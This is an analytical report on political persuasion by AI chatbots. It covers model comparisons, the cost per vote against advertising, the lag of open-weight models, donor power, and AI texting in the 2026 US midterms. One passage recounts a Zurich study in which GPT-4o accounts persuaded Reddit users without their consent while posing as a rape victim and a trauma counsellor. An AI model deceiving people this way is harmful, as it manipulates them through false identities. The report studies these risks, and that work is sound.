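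The immigration comparison is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the video or a chatbot within one survey. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used a result of 9.7 points from the earlier experiment and adjusted it to 5.9 to match the new participants. The models' average of 13.6 exceeds both figures. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, several times what an advocate can say in a minute, so part of their lead probably comes from the format.

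In November 2025, the researchers tested Grok 4 again, along with newer models from three of the companies, on 6,157 people. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on one of the same two issues. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. The last column below gives each model's score on an index of general capability, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

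| Model | Average effect | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 153 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 147 |

The averages are imprecise, with standard errors of about three to five points, because the effects varied a lot between issues and sides. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise. Claude's effect was 16.7 points, GPT-5's 14.5 and Grok's 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. The six-point gap between Claude and Grok is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5 easily could be.

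Grok 4 was used in both experiments, so it provides a rough baseline for measuring progress. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with its August model to 6.0 with its November model, while OpenAI went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. The participants and the positions argued also changed, so this is only weak evidence that the newer models were more persuasive.

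General capability doesn't explain the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index but were the most and least persuasive of the four. Gemini 3 has the highest score (the figure is for its Pro version) but came third. Grok 4 was also less persuasive than GPT-5, although Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-5. This fits the 2025 finding that size is a poor predictor of persuasiveness among models that companies trained themselves.

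Choosing the right prompt mattered about as much as choosing the right model. The information prompt helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August, from 17.1 points to 12.7. The two best combinations, GPT-5 with the plain prompt and Claude with the information prompt, had nearly equal effects. A campaign can find such differences without owning a model, by testing combinations as campaigns already test advertisements.

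Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conversations. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 urged people unusually often to take action, such as calling their state representative, and people's opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. But the appeals may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause, since a model may call for action because the other person is already changing their mind. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, which fits poorly with the theory that AI persuades by making many factual claims.

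### User data and speed

Companies that run popular assistants know a great deal about their users, but personal data added little to persuasion in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. However, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the wider literature's findings on personalisation as conflicting.

Regular use may matter more than a detailed profile of the user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close participants felt to it and how useful and competent they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. This suggests that a company's advantage might lie in daily contact with its users, though the study didn't measure political persuasion.

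Training a reward model requires data about which conversations succeed, which are different from data about the listener. Businesses can collect such data in their everyday work. A travel company, for example, soon learns whether a price negotiation succeeded. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that Alibaba's travel company Fliggy trained to negotiate prices and tested in 9,653 real customer conversations. The agent succeeded in its task 5.9 percentage points more often than the dialogue system it was compared with. A company that runs a chatbot, however, rarely learns how its users vote, so its huge store of conversations may be less useful for training political persuasion than it looks.

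Speed gives people who use AI an advantage over people who don't, but it gives one AI company little advantage over another. Limiting AI to a human pace and length removed its lead over expert debaters, and any modern model, including a free one, can write far faster than a person.

### Unreleased models and usage rules

A company could use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it, so that rivals could not rent or study it. Nobody has measured how much this would help, since all the experiments above used public models or versions that the researchers had trained themselves. The weak link between capability and persuasion suggests that a private model that is only better at mathematics or programming might not be much more persuasive. A private model trained to persuade would more plausibly give its owner an advantage, especially if the owner can measure how well it persuades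 real users.

Companies can also restrict what customers do with their models while exempting themselves. Such restrictions hardly mattered in these experiments, where the chatbots agreed to persuade in every conversation in August 2025 and Claude declined in only one in November. But arguing about the minimum wage is an ordinary political activity, and models may refuse more often when someone asks for deception or extremist propaganda.

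Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can remove such restrictions, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, and no company can close their accounts. These users and the companies that own the best models therefore have the most freedom, while the leading companies' paying customers have less.

### How long a lead lasts

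Open-weight models catch up with the frontier within months. Epoch AI first estimated the average lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives four months for the period since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured the lag as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may be longer.

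The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in computer security, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found one of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. None of these measurements covers persuasion, and persuasion doesn't track general capability closely enough to assume the same lag.

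Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues had people discuss a universal basic income with either DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, about two thirds of Claude's 0.82. These estimates are imprecise, and the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large as measured.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an average opinion shift of 3.97 for the open-weight GLM-4.7, compared with 2.69 for GPT-5.2 and 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro. This is weaker evidence about voters, because the report also counts changing other models' opinions as persuasion.

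Computing power gives another rough estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek V3.2 took about a sixteenth as much computing power to train as GPT-5. If each tenfold increase still adds 1.59 points, that difference would add about 1.9 points, although the trend may not hold between models trained so differently.

Even a short lead could matter in the last weeks before an election, which are the most valuable because much of a conversation's effect fades within a month. A company with sole use of a better persuader for three months could cover all of those weeks, and it could renew its lead with each new model. But rivals can normally rent a leading closed model as soon as it goes on sale. The wait for an open-weight copy matters mainly to people whom the companies refuse to serve, and to everyone when the best model is kept private.

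### Concentration or diffusion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. It could strengthen the users with the most resources, such as large companies, campaigns and states. It could also strengthen the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppliers could have this influence even if every user had equal access.

But they also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents, and that conversations full of information could leave citizens better informed. The second benefit depends on accuracy, and in their experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. It also depends on what the conversations replace, since much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading too.

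Diffusion can also be harmful. The small groups that gain from cheap persuasive AI could include extremists and people trying to cause unrest in another country, as Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025. Open-weight models would help these groups, as they help charities, because nobody can refuse them service.

So far, there is little evidence that model quality alone will concentrate power among users. The leading public models differ by a few points per conversation, a good prompt can make up much of the difference, and open-weight models are not far behind. The argument that suppliers could gain power is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that many people depend on a few companies' models, not that those companies have a large technical lead. Campaigns that a company turns away can switch to open-weight models, which limits suppliers' power over them. Ordinary users are less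 protected, because they may never notice what their assistant declines to argue.

A campaign with a less persuasive model can also make up for it by holding more conversations. On the minimum wage, a campaign using Grok 4 would have needed about 56% more conversations than one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to win over the same number of people. Campaigns often differ in reach by much more than that.

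## The cost of reaching and persuading a voter

A campaign with a persuasive chatbot still has to get voters to talk to it. In Zaller's terms, most experiments on AI persuasion measure only whether people accept a message, not what it takes for them to receive it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of both steps and compared chatbots with advertisements.

Their comparison rests on a simple formula:

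cost per changed vote = cost per person reached ÷ effect per person

The effect is the average change in the probability that someone votes the campaign's way, so one percentage point is 0.01. If a leaflet costs 50 cents to print and deliver, and raises that probability by half a point on average among the people who get it, each vote costs $0.50 ÷ 0.005, or $100. An expensive conversation can therefore be good value if it persuades enough people. Money spent on even a very persuasive chatbot can be wasted if hardly anyone will talk to it.

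### A vote by advertisement and a vote by chatbot

Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and after five weeks the effect of each was about five points. In a second experiment, which used a newer Claude model, three issues and advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, the chatbot again had no consistent advantage.

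Both methods therefore start with the same lasting effect in a survey, five percentage points. For the advertisement, the researchers assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive in real life, where people look away or leave the room. That leaves 0.05 points, or one vote for every 2,000 views. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 views of a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip had recently cost about $50, so each vote costs about $100.

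For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it and kept the full five points each time.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The unpaid invitation cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Simon is right that persuasion is now very cheap in theory, and running the model added only about five cents per conversation. But nearly 99% of the total cost of $3.68 per conversation went on getting someone's attention, so a free model would have lowered the cost per vote by just $1.

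The table also counts any conversation in which the person wrote at least one message. In the paid version, 102 people wrote one message but only 73 wrote a second. The median participant in the surveys exchanged four or five turns with the chatbot. If only the 73 longer conversations persuaded anyone, the cost per vote in that row would rise from $53 to about $73.

### Running out of people to talk to

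Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States. Chen and colleagues estimate that if all of them talked to the chatbot, the campaign would gain about 5,500 votes. Meta has a far larger audience, but fewer than one in 100 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation wrote two or more messages. Showing the invitation to 130 million American adults, roughly half the total, would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Even these estimates may be too high, because a university ran the advertisement and people tend to respond to universities more than to other organisations.

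Campaigns that used AI to text voters in 2026 had a similar yield, about one conversation per 100 texts. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports just over 10,000 conversations from messages to more than a million Wisconsin voters, and a firm quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* had 20,000 to 30,000 from two and a half million texts. At that rate, each cent per text adds about a dollar to the cost of a conversation.

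Chen and colleagues conclude that advertising is much easier to scale up, although they estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win only 21,000 votes, fewer than the chatbot's 57,000. A campaign can run advertisements for several months and on many channels, while people who have ignored one invitation to chat will probably ignore the next.

A campaign that could gain at most 57,000 votes nationwide could still decide a very close state. About six million people voted in Florida in 2000, and the result would have changed if 269 of them had switched sides. At the same response rate, showing the invitation to six million people would gain roughly 2,650 votes for about $200,000.

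### A discount for one side only

The weakest part of the comparison is that Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of its size in the survey but didn't cut the chatbot's. They acknowledge this.

The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, who estimated how much of the effect a YouTube advertisement would keep in the real world. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest because field experiments often find almost no effect and because experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

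The table below recalculates the cost per vote, applying the same discount to the advertisement and the chatbot. The advertisement's $100 and the chatbot's $48 and $74 are Chen and colleagues' own results. The other figures follow directly from their prices and the formula.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Cheapest chat ($2.39) | Dearest chat ($3.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
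| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 | $123 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |

In every row, the chatbot costs about 48 to 74 times as much per vote as the advertisement, because a conversation has the same effect in the survey as a view but costs that many times as much. To be cheaper, the chatbot would have to keep at least 48 times as large a share of its effect as the advertisement does, which is impossible if advertisements keep more than about 2% of theirs. The finding that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends on the most pessimistic of the 12 experts being nearly right about advertisements.

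That expert may well have been nearly right, at least about general elections. If a single view kept 14% of its effect, it would move people by 0.7 points, which is above the top of the range Kalla and Broockman found for any kind of contact in the last two months of a general election (0.55 points). A campaign could also win 100,000 votes for about $700,000, and campaigns would presumably have noticed if they could win votes that cheaply. The 14% figure is more believable for ballot measures, where field experiments have found an average effect of about three points.

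The two discounts need not be equal. The experts were thinking of people who have to sit through an advertisement before their video starts. Someone who types replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention, so a conversation should lose less of its effect. A campaign that recruited people on Prolific would be repeating the original experiment, so it would need a discount only for people who change their opinion but not their vote. But the transcripts that Chen and colleagues compared suggest that people who answered the Meta invitation engaged less than those on Prolific, so some discount is needed for conversations with people recruited that way.

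All these prices assume a lasting effect of five points, which was measured on a policy rather than a candidate. If the shifts of 3.9 and 1.5 points in the 2024 presidential experiment are treated as votes, and a third of each shift lasts, each vote would cost between about $180 and $740 at the same prices per conversation, with no discount applied.

Better models, however, would lower the cost. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments followed a script based on canvassers' training that emphasized listening and sympathy, which later proved less persuasive than listing facts. In later tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 18.7 points on average. If the same share of that effect lasted five weeks, the cost would fall from between $48 and $74 to between about $33 and $51. That saving is useful, but a campaign would save much more by finding a cheaper way to start conversations.

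The data suggest that a chatbot isn't a dramatically cheaper way to win a vote than an advertisement if its operator has to pay for an audience, and it could easily be more expensive. But the data aren't enough to establish whether chatbots or advertisements are cheaper.

### Where are the effects in real politics?

Tadepalli looked for signs that AI was winning elections in the 2026 midterms and found none. We would expect some if AI can beat world champion debaters and anyone can rent it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what we would see if voters had swung late towards the side using more AI. One campaign that texted voters with a chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of them.

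Tadepalli's explanation is that the experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source. A canvasser at the door has none of these advantages. Simon makes much the same argument and adds that people with settled views may be hard to persuade even when they are listening.

The research group Forethought reaches a more mixed verdict. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a very broad sense, which includes deception, building relationships and capturing attention. The ranking is therefore compatible with the finding that AI wins typed arguments. Linch gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, though with moderate uncertainty.

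Hackenburg and colleagues, who found the largest advantages for AI, share some of these doubts. In their comparison of AI with expert humans, they point out that online content varies far more in how much exposure it gets than in how persuasive each exposure is. They also note that platforms can require users to verify their identity, which keeps chatbots from reaching many of the people they might persuade. The median conversation in their study lasted 14 minutes, which is a lot to ask of someone who isn't being paid.

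The evidence that people will dismiss an argument because it comes from a machine is poor. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. Knowing that the other side is a machine may do more to stop people from starting a conversation than to protect them from being persuaded during one.

### Why the midterms are a weak test

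Much of the money that Tadepalli counts was spent on advertisements made with AI's help. The experiments found a large advantage for conversations, not for videos with AI-generated pictures, so the failure of those advertisements is weak evidence about how well chatbots persuade.

An effect from chatbots would also have been nearly impossible to detect. If 1% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and one in 20 of them switches sides as a result, the campaign gains 0.05% of the electorate. That changes the margin by a tenth of a point, while the polls were wrong by about four points. Even an experiment on the whole electorate would need about 16 million voters in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 points, by the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes.

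A campaign could run a much easier experiment by taking only the people who reply to its texts, giving half of them a persuasive chatbot and the other half a chatbot that talks about something else, and surveying them all a few weeks later. About 1,600 survey respondents in each group would be enough to detect a five-point effect. Kalla and Broockman used placebo conversations in the same way with canvassers. Until campaigns publish such tests, there will be little direct evidence about how well their chatbots persuade.

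Because small effects are hard to detect, the midterm results can't rule out that chatbots persuade the people they reach. But an effect too small to detect is also too small to matter outside the closest races, unless many more people start talking to chatbots about politics.

That could still happen, because campaigns have only begun to use them. Convos, a company that sells AI texting, worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July, WNYC reports. Slow adoption might mean that the product doesn't work, but it might equally mean that campaigns find it hard to tell whether anything works, since they have spent heavily for decades on methods with no measurable effect.

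Researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to argue with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, without their knowledge or consent. Linch reports that the AI's accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The same model ranked only around the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which paid raters judged arguments it wrote in the style of the forum. Linch takes the gap as tentative evidence that laboratory tests understate what models can do, partly because the researchers' accounts lied freely. One pretended to be a rape victim, and another a trauma counsellor.

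The two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, and Chen and colleagues warn that such judgements rarely match how much an argument changes people's views. The forum is also unusual because its users come to have their minds changed. The case is still good evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey, and it fits the view that the main obstacle is finding people willing to listen.

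### Persuasion by telephone

Most of the evidence so far is about typed conversations, but AI can now also hold phone conversations. This matters for cost because a phone call reaches people who would never click on an invitation to chat.

Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, led the largest political test, published in *PNAS* in 2026. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) reports that his team recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the two issues and to a caller with a male or female voice, keeping the groups balanced by gender and party.

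Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study, describes how the calls worked. Software transcribed the participant's speech, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. The AI asked what the person thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Each call took only two or three minutes. Participants knew beforehand that the caller was an AI, but it didn't repeat this during the call.

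On average, the calls moved people towards the side the AI argued for. Opinions shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women changed their minds more than men. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of subgroups and needs further testing.

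The experiment shows that AI can persuade people by voice, and in a much shorter conversation than the 14-minute typed ones. It doesn't show that AI is better at this than a human caller, because it included no human callers. An AI on the phone also can't use its advantage in writing speed. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a study of 4,100 people, found that some AI voices did about as well as human callers in many of its tests. This is only a hint about political calls, because giving in to a scam is very different from changing a political opinion.

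Busby's participants, like those in the typed experiments, had signed up for the research, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to get a stranger to pick up the phone and stay on the line. Under the formula, a completed call with a lasting effect of one point would have to cost less than $1 to beat an advertisement at $100 per vote. If only one call in 50 were completed, the campaign would have to spend less than two cents on each number it dialled.

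## How AI could add to the advantage of large donors

Cheaper persuasion gives large donors an advantage only if they gain more from it than their opponents do. They might, because AI lets them pay for work that used to need volunteers, and because rich campaigns can get more out of testing and data. There are also good reasons to expect their opponents to gain more.

### What AI lets money buy

Volunteers are one of the few resources that a poor campaign can have more of than a rich one. They also choose whom to work for, so an unpopular campaign has trouble finding any. AI weakens this constraint because a campaign can buy software to hold conversations that nobody would hold for free. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, calls its product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". The product answers within 30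 seconds in any language.

Campaigns could always hire people to persuade voters, but people are expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the professional canvassers in their 2026 experiments £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. Running the chatbot in Chen and colleagues' study added about five cents per conversation. The total saving is proportionally smaller than the difference between these figures, because most of the cost is in finding someone willing to talk. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that because AI outperformed experts as well as amateurs, rich organisations could use it to replace their professional persuaders, not just to assist them.

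Testing advertisements also favours richer campaigns, as Hewitt and colleagues found, because a better advertisement is worth more to a campaign that can show it widely. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and finds an advertisement that persuades 10% more people. The improvement is worth $500,000 to a campaign with $5 million of airtime, but only $10,000 to one with $100,000, so only the richer campaign would pay for the test. If AI cut the price to $5,000, both would run it, and the poorer campaign would gain an improvement its rival already had. Cheaper tests could therefore reduce the richer campaign's advantage. The price of a test may not fall that far, however, because AI can draft the advertisements but a campaign still has to pay people to watch them.

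Conversations with voters also produce data. NPR reports that AI texting platforms record what each voter wants, and that campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. A campaign that can afford to text a million people will learn more than one that texts ten thousand. In experiments, personalising arguments has done little to make them more persuasive, so the data may be most useful for choosing one message for everyone or finding supporters who need a reminder to vote.

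Finally, donors can use their influence to win policies that protect their wealth. For example, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how the largest groups funded by the AI industry want a single national framework for AI that overrides state laws, and how they try to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules. If they succeed, AI companies will face fewer restrictions and may have more money to spend on the next election.

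### A simple contest

A small model makes the argument about volunteers more precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

Two sides compete, and each side's share of influence equals its share of the total effort. Side A puts in three units of money, while side B puts in one unit of money and two units of volunteer work, so each has 50% of the influence.

Now suppose that AI multiplies what money buys by *k*, for both sides, and doesn't change what volunteers can do. A's effort becomes 3*k* and B's becomes *k* + 2, which gives:

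A's share = 3*k* ÷ (4*k* + 2)

The last column of the table assumes instead that AI also doubles what volunteers achieve, for example by drafting their messages, so B's effort is *k* + 4.

| How much AI multiplies what money buys | A's share if volunteers gain nothing | A's share if volunteers achieve twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 62.5% |
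| No limit | 75% | 75% |

However powerful AI becomes, A never gets more than 75%, its share of the money. In this model, AI helps A by making B's volunteers count for less, not by making the money more unequal. If neither side had any volunteers, A would have 75% from the start and AI would change nothing. The model therefore predicts that AI will help the wealthier side most in contests where popular enthusiasm used to offset its money.

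The last column shows that the result depends on whether AI raises the value of money more than the value of volunteers. If it doubles both, the two sides stay level. Volunteers may also keep an advantage that money can't buy, because they can text their friends, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

The 75% ceiling holds only if both sides can use AI. If only A could, a fivefold gain would give it 83% of the influence, and larger gains could push its share towards 100%. But A is less likely to be the only side with AI, because the leading models are open to nearly any campaign that can pay.

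The model also holds budgets fixed, though donors might give more if each dollar bought more influence. It also leaves out how influence translates into votes. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party whatever either side spends, so a large change in A's share of influence could move very few votes.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Low prices for AI tools may help poor campaigns more than rich ones, because rich campaigns already have skilled staff. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters, although he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than most campaigns' staff and volunteers could manage.

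Returns to spending also diminish, because a campaign usually starts with the voters who are easiest to reach and persuade, and each further dollar goes to harder ones. The contest model does not include this effect. If influence grew only with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort had twice the influence, a fivefold gain from AI would raise A's share to 59% instead of 68%, and the ceiling would be 63%.

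Many voters now ignore campaign texts, according to Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, and Apple and other companies have added filters that move them out of the main inbox. One Ohio voter told NPR of receiving up to five political messages a day. If AI lets every campaign send more messages, each message will probably get less attention. This limits what a rich campaign can gain, but it could also hurt poor ones, because voters tired of one campaign's texts may ignore everyone's.

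Large donors also oppose one another, so some of their spending cancels out. But the spending is unlikely to cancel out completely, because one party usually has more rich donors than the other.

### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

US law lets a person give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. But anyone can give any amount to a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. In 2026 a very small number of people supplied most of this money. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports a New York Times count of 20 people who together put more than $2 billion into federal races. It also cites OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, which found that 1% of donors gave 98% of the donations to outside groups and that 100 people accounted for 64% of the spending.

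The concentration is part of a longer trend. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) compares the top 40 midterm donors since *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that removed limits on independent political spending by companies and unions. The group now gives more money, favours Republicans more and is less open about its giving. Cryptocurrency companies have moved up the list, and labour unions have disappeared from it.

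The table shows five of the largest donors, using OpenSecrets' figures for donations to outside groups up to mid-October.

| Donor | Amount | Main aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $445.5 million | Republican in the Texas Senate race, other close races | Lost Texas; Democrats won Congress |
| Richard Uihlein | $142 million | Republicans in the House and Senate | Democrats won both |
| Jeff Yass | $109 million | Republican for governor of Ohio | Lost, 45% to 52% |
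| Miriam Adelson | $66.1 million | Republicans in close Senate races | Democrats won the Senate |
| Michael Bloomberg | $57.9 million | Democrats in the House and for governor | Democrats won the House and most governorships |

Musk's total rose to $486 million after the final filings, nearly $200 million more than he gave in 2024, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, spent $471 million, including $170 million in the last three weeks, and had $3.5 million left by late November, according to Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026). Adding these sums would count some money twice, because super PACs get their money from donors such as Adelson.

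The Texas race was probably the clearest case of money failing. Musk put more than $200 million into it, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). The Republican, Ken Paxton, still lost to James Talarico, in a state Trump had carried by double digits two years earlier. At Chen and colleagues' rough price of $100 per changed vote, $200 million would have changed two million votes. That is hard to believe, because it means Paxton would have lost by about four million more votes without Musk. A price that holds for a campaign's first few million dollars evidently doesn't hold when spending reaches $200 million. The comparison isn't exact, because Musk's own group, America PAC, concentrated on getting Republicans to vote rather than on changing minds.

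### What the AI industry's money bought

People who made their money from AI were also among the donors, but their spending is separate from persuasion by AI. A super PAC with money from an AI company can buy the same television advertisements as any other, so its success or failure is little evidence of how well chatbots persuade.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two opposed networks:

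- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports.

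Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Sledge puts the total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second, even though Public First outspent Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to call the result a victory for light regulation.

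After that, the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

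### Why wins and losses are poor evidence

Super PACs advertise their win rates, which are easy to inflate. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency group, boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Small donations to likely winners raise a group's win rate and also reward politicians for being friendly to the industry.

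The losses are hard to interpret too, because nobody knows how the losing candidates would have done without the money. White's earlier *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that the side cryptocurrency and AI groups supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the morning after the election. But donors often send the most money to candidates who are in trouble, so those candidates can lose even if the spending helps. The whole country also swung towards the Democrats, while most of the largest donors backed Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) adds that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

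Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 Senate race in Ohio is strong evidence of whether cryptocurrency money sways elections. When the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took the credit. In 2026, cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep him out, and he won. The results probably differed for reasons that had little to do with Fairshake.

The midterms rule out the strongest claims about money, since hundreds of millions of dollars couldn't guarantee a Senate seat in a friendly state and record sums couldn't overcome a national swing. The results are still compatible with an effect of a point or two, which would be enough to decide a close race in a calmer year. The pattern across contests also roughly fits the results of field experiments, since persuasion is easier when voters can't rely on party labels. In competitive primaries, $30.8 million of the cryptocurrency groups'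 $48.5 million went to winners, but Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races.

Losing may also weaken these groups' influence in Congress. White argues that much of this influence comes from lawmakers' fear of what the groups could spend. A politician who thinks a super PAC could end their career may vote its way even if the group never persuades a voter. That threat is less convincing after 2026. If AI made the groups' spending visibly more effective, the threat could become convincing again, and donors would gain influence over policy well before most voters had talked to a chatbot.

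### How campaigns used AI to talk to voters

Campaigns that used AI for conversations in 2026 mostly did so by text message. NPR reports that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and that the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos advises its clients to send one sentence, an introduction and then a question. The system draws on material the campaign has approved, such as its website and the candidate's past remarks.

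Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages, so between 0.5% and 2% of the people texted have a long conversation. That share is small, but texts are cheap, and a campaign with enough money can send millions.

The best-documented case is the April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. An outside group, Defend Our Courts, supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and used Convos to send AI texts to more than a million voters it had identified as undecided. The texts led to about 10,000 conversations. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes Carroll's view that grassroots organisations always wanted to do this but never could at such a scale. The case is also a good example of money replacing volunteer work, since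 an outside group with a budget started the conversations.

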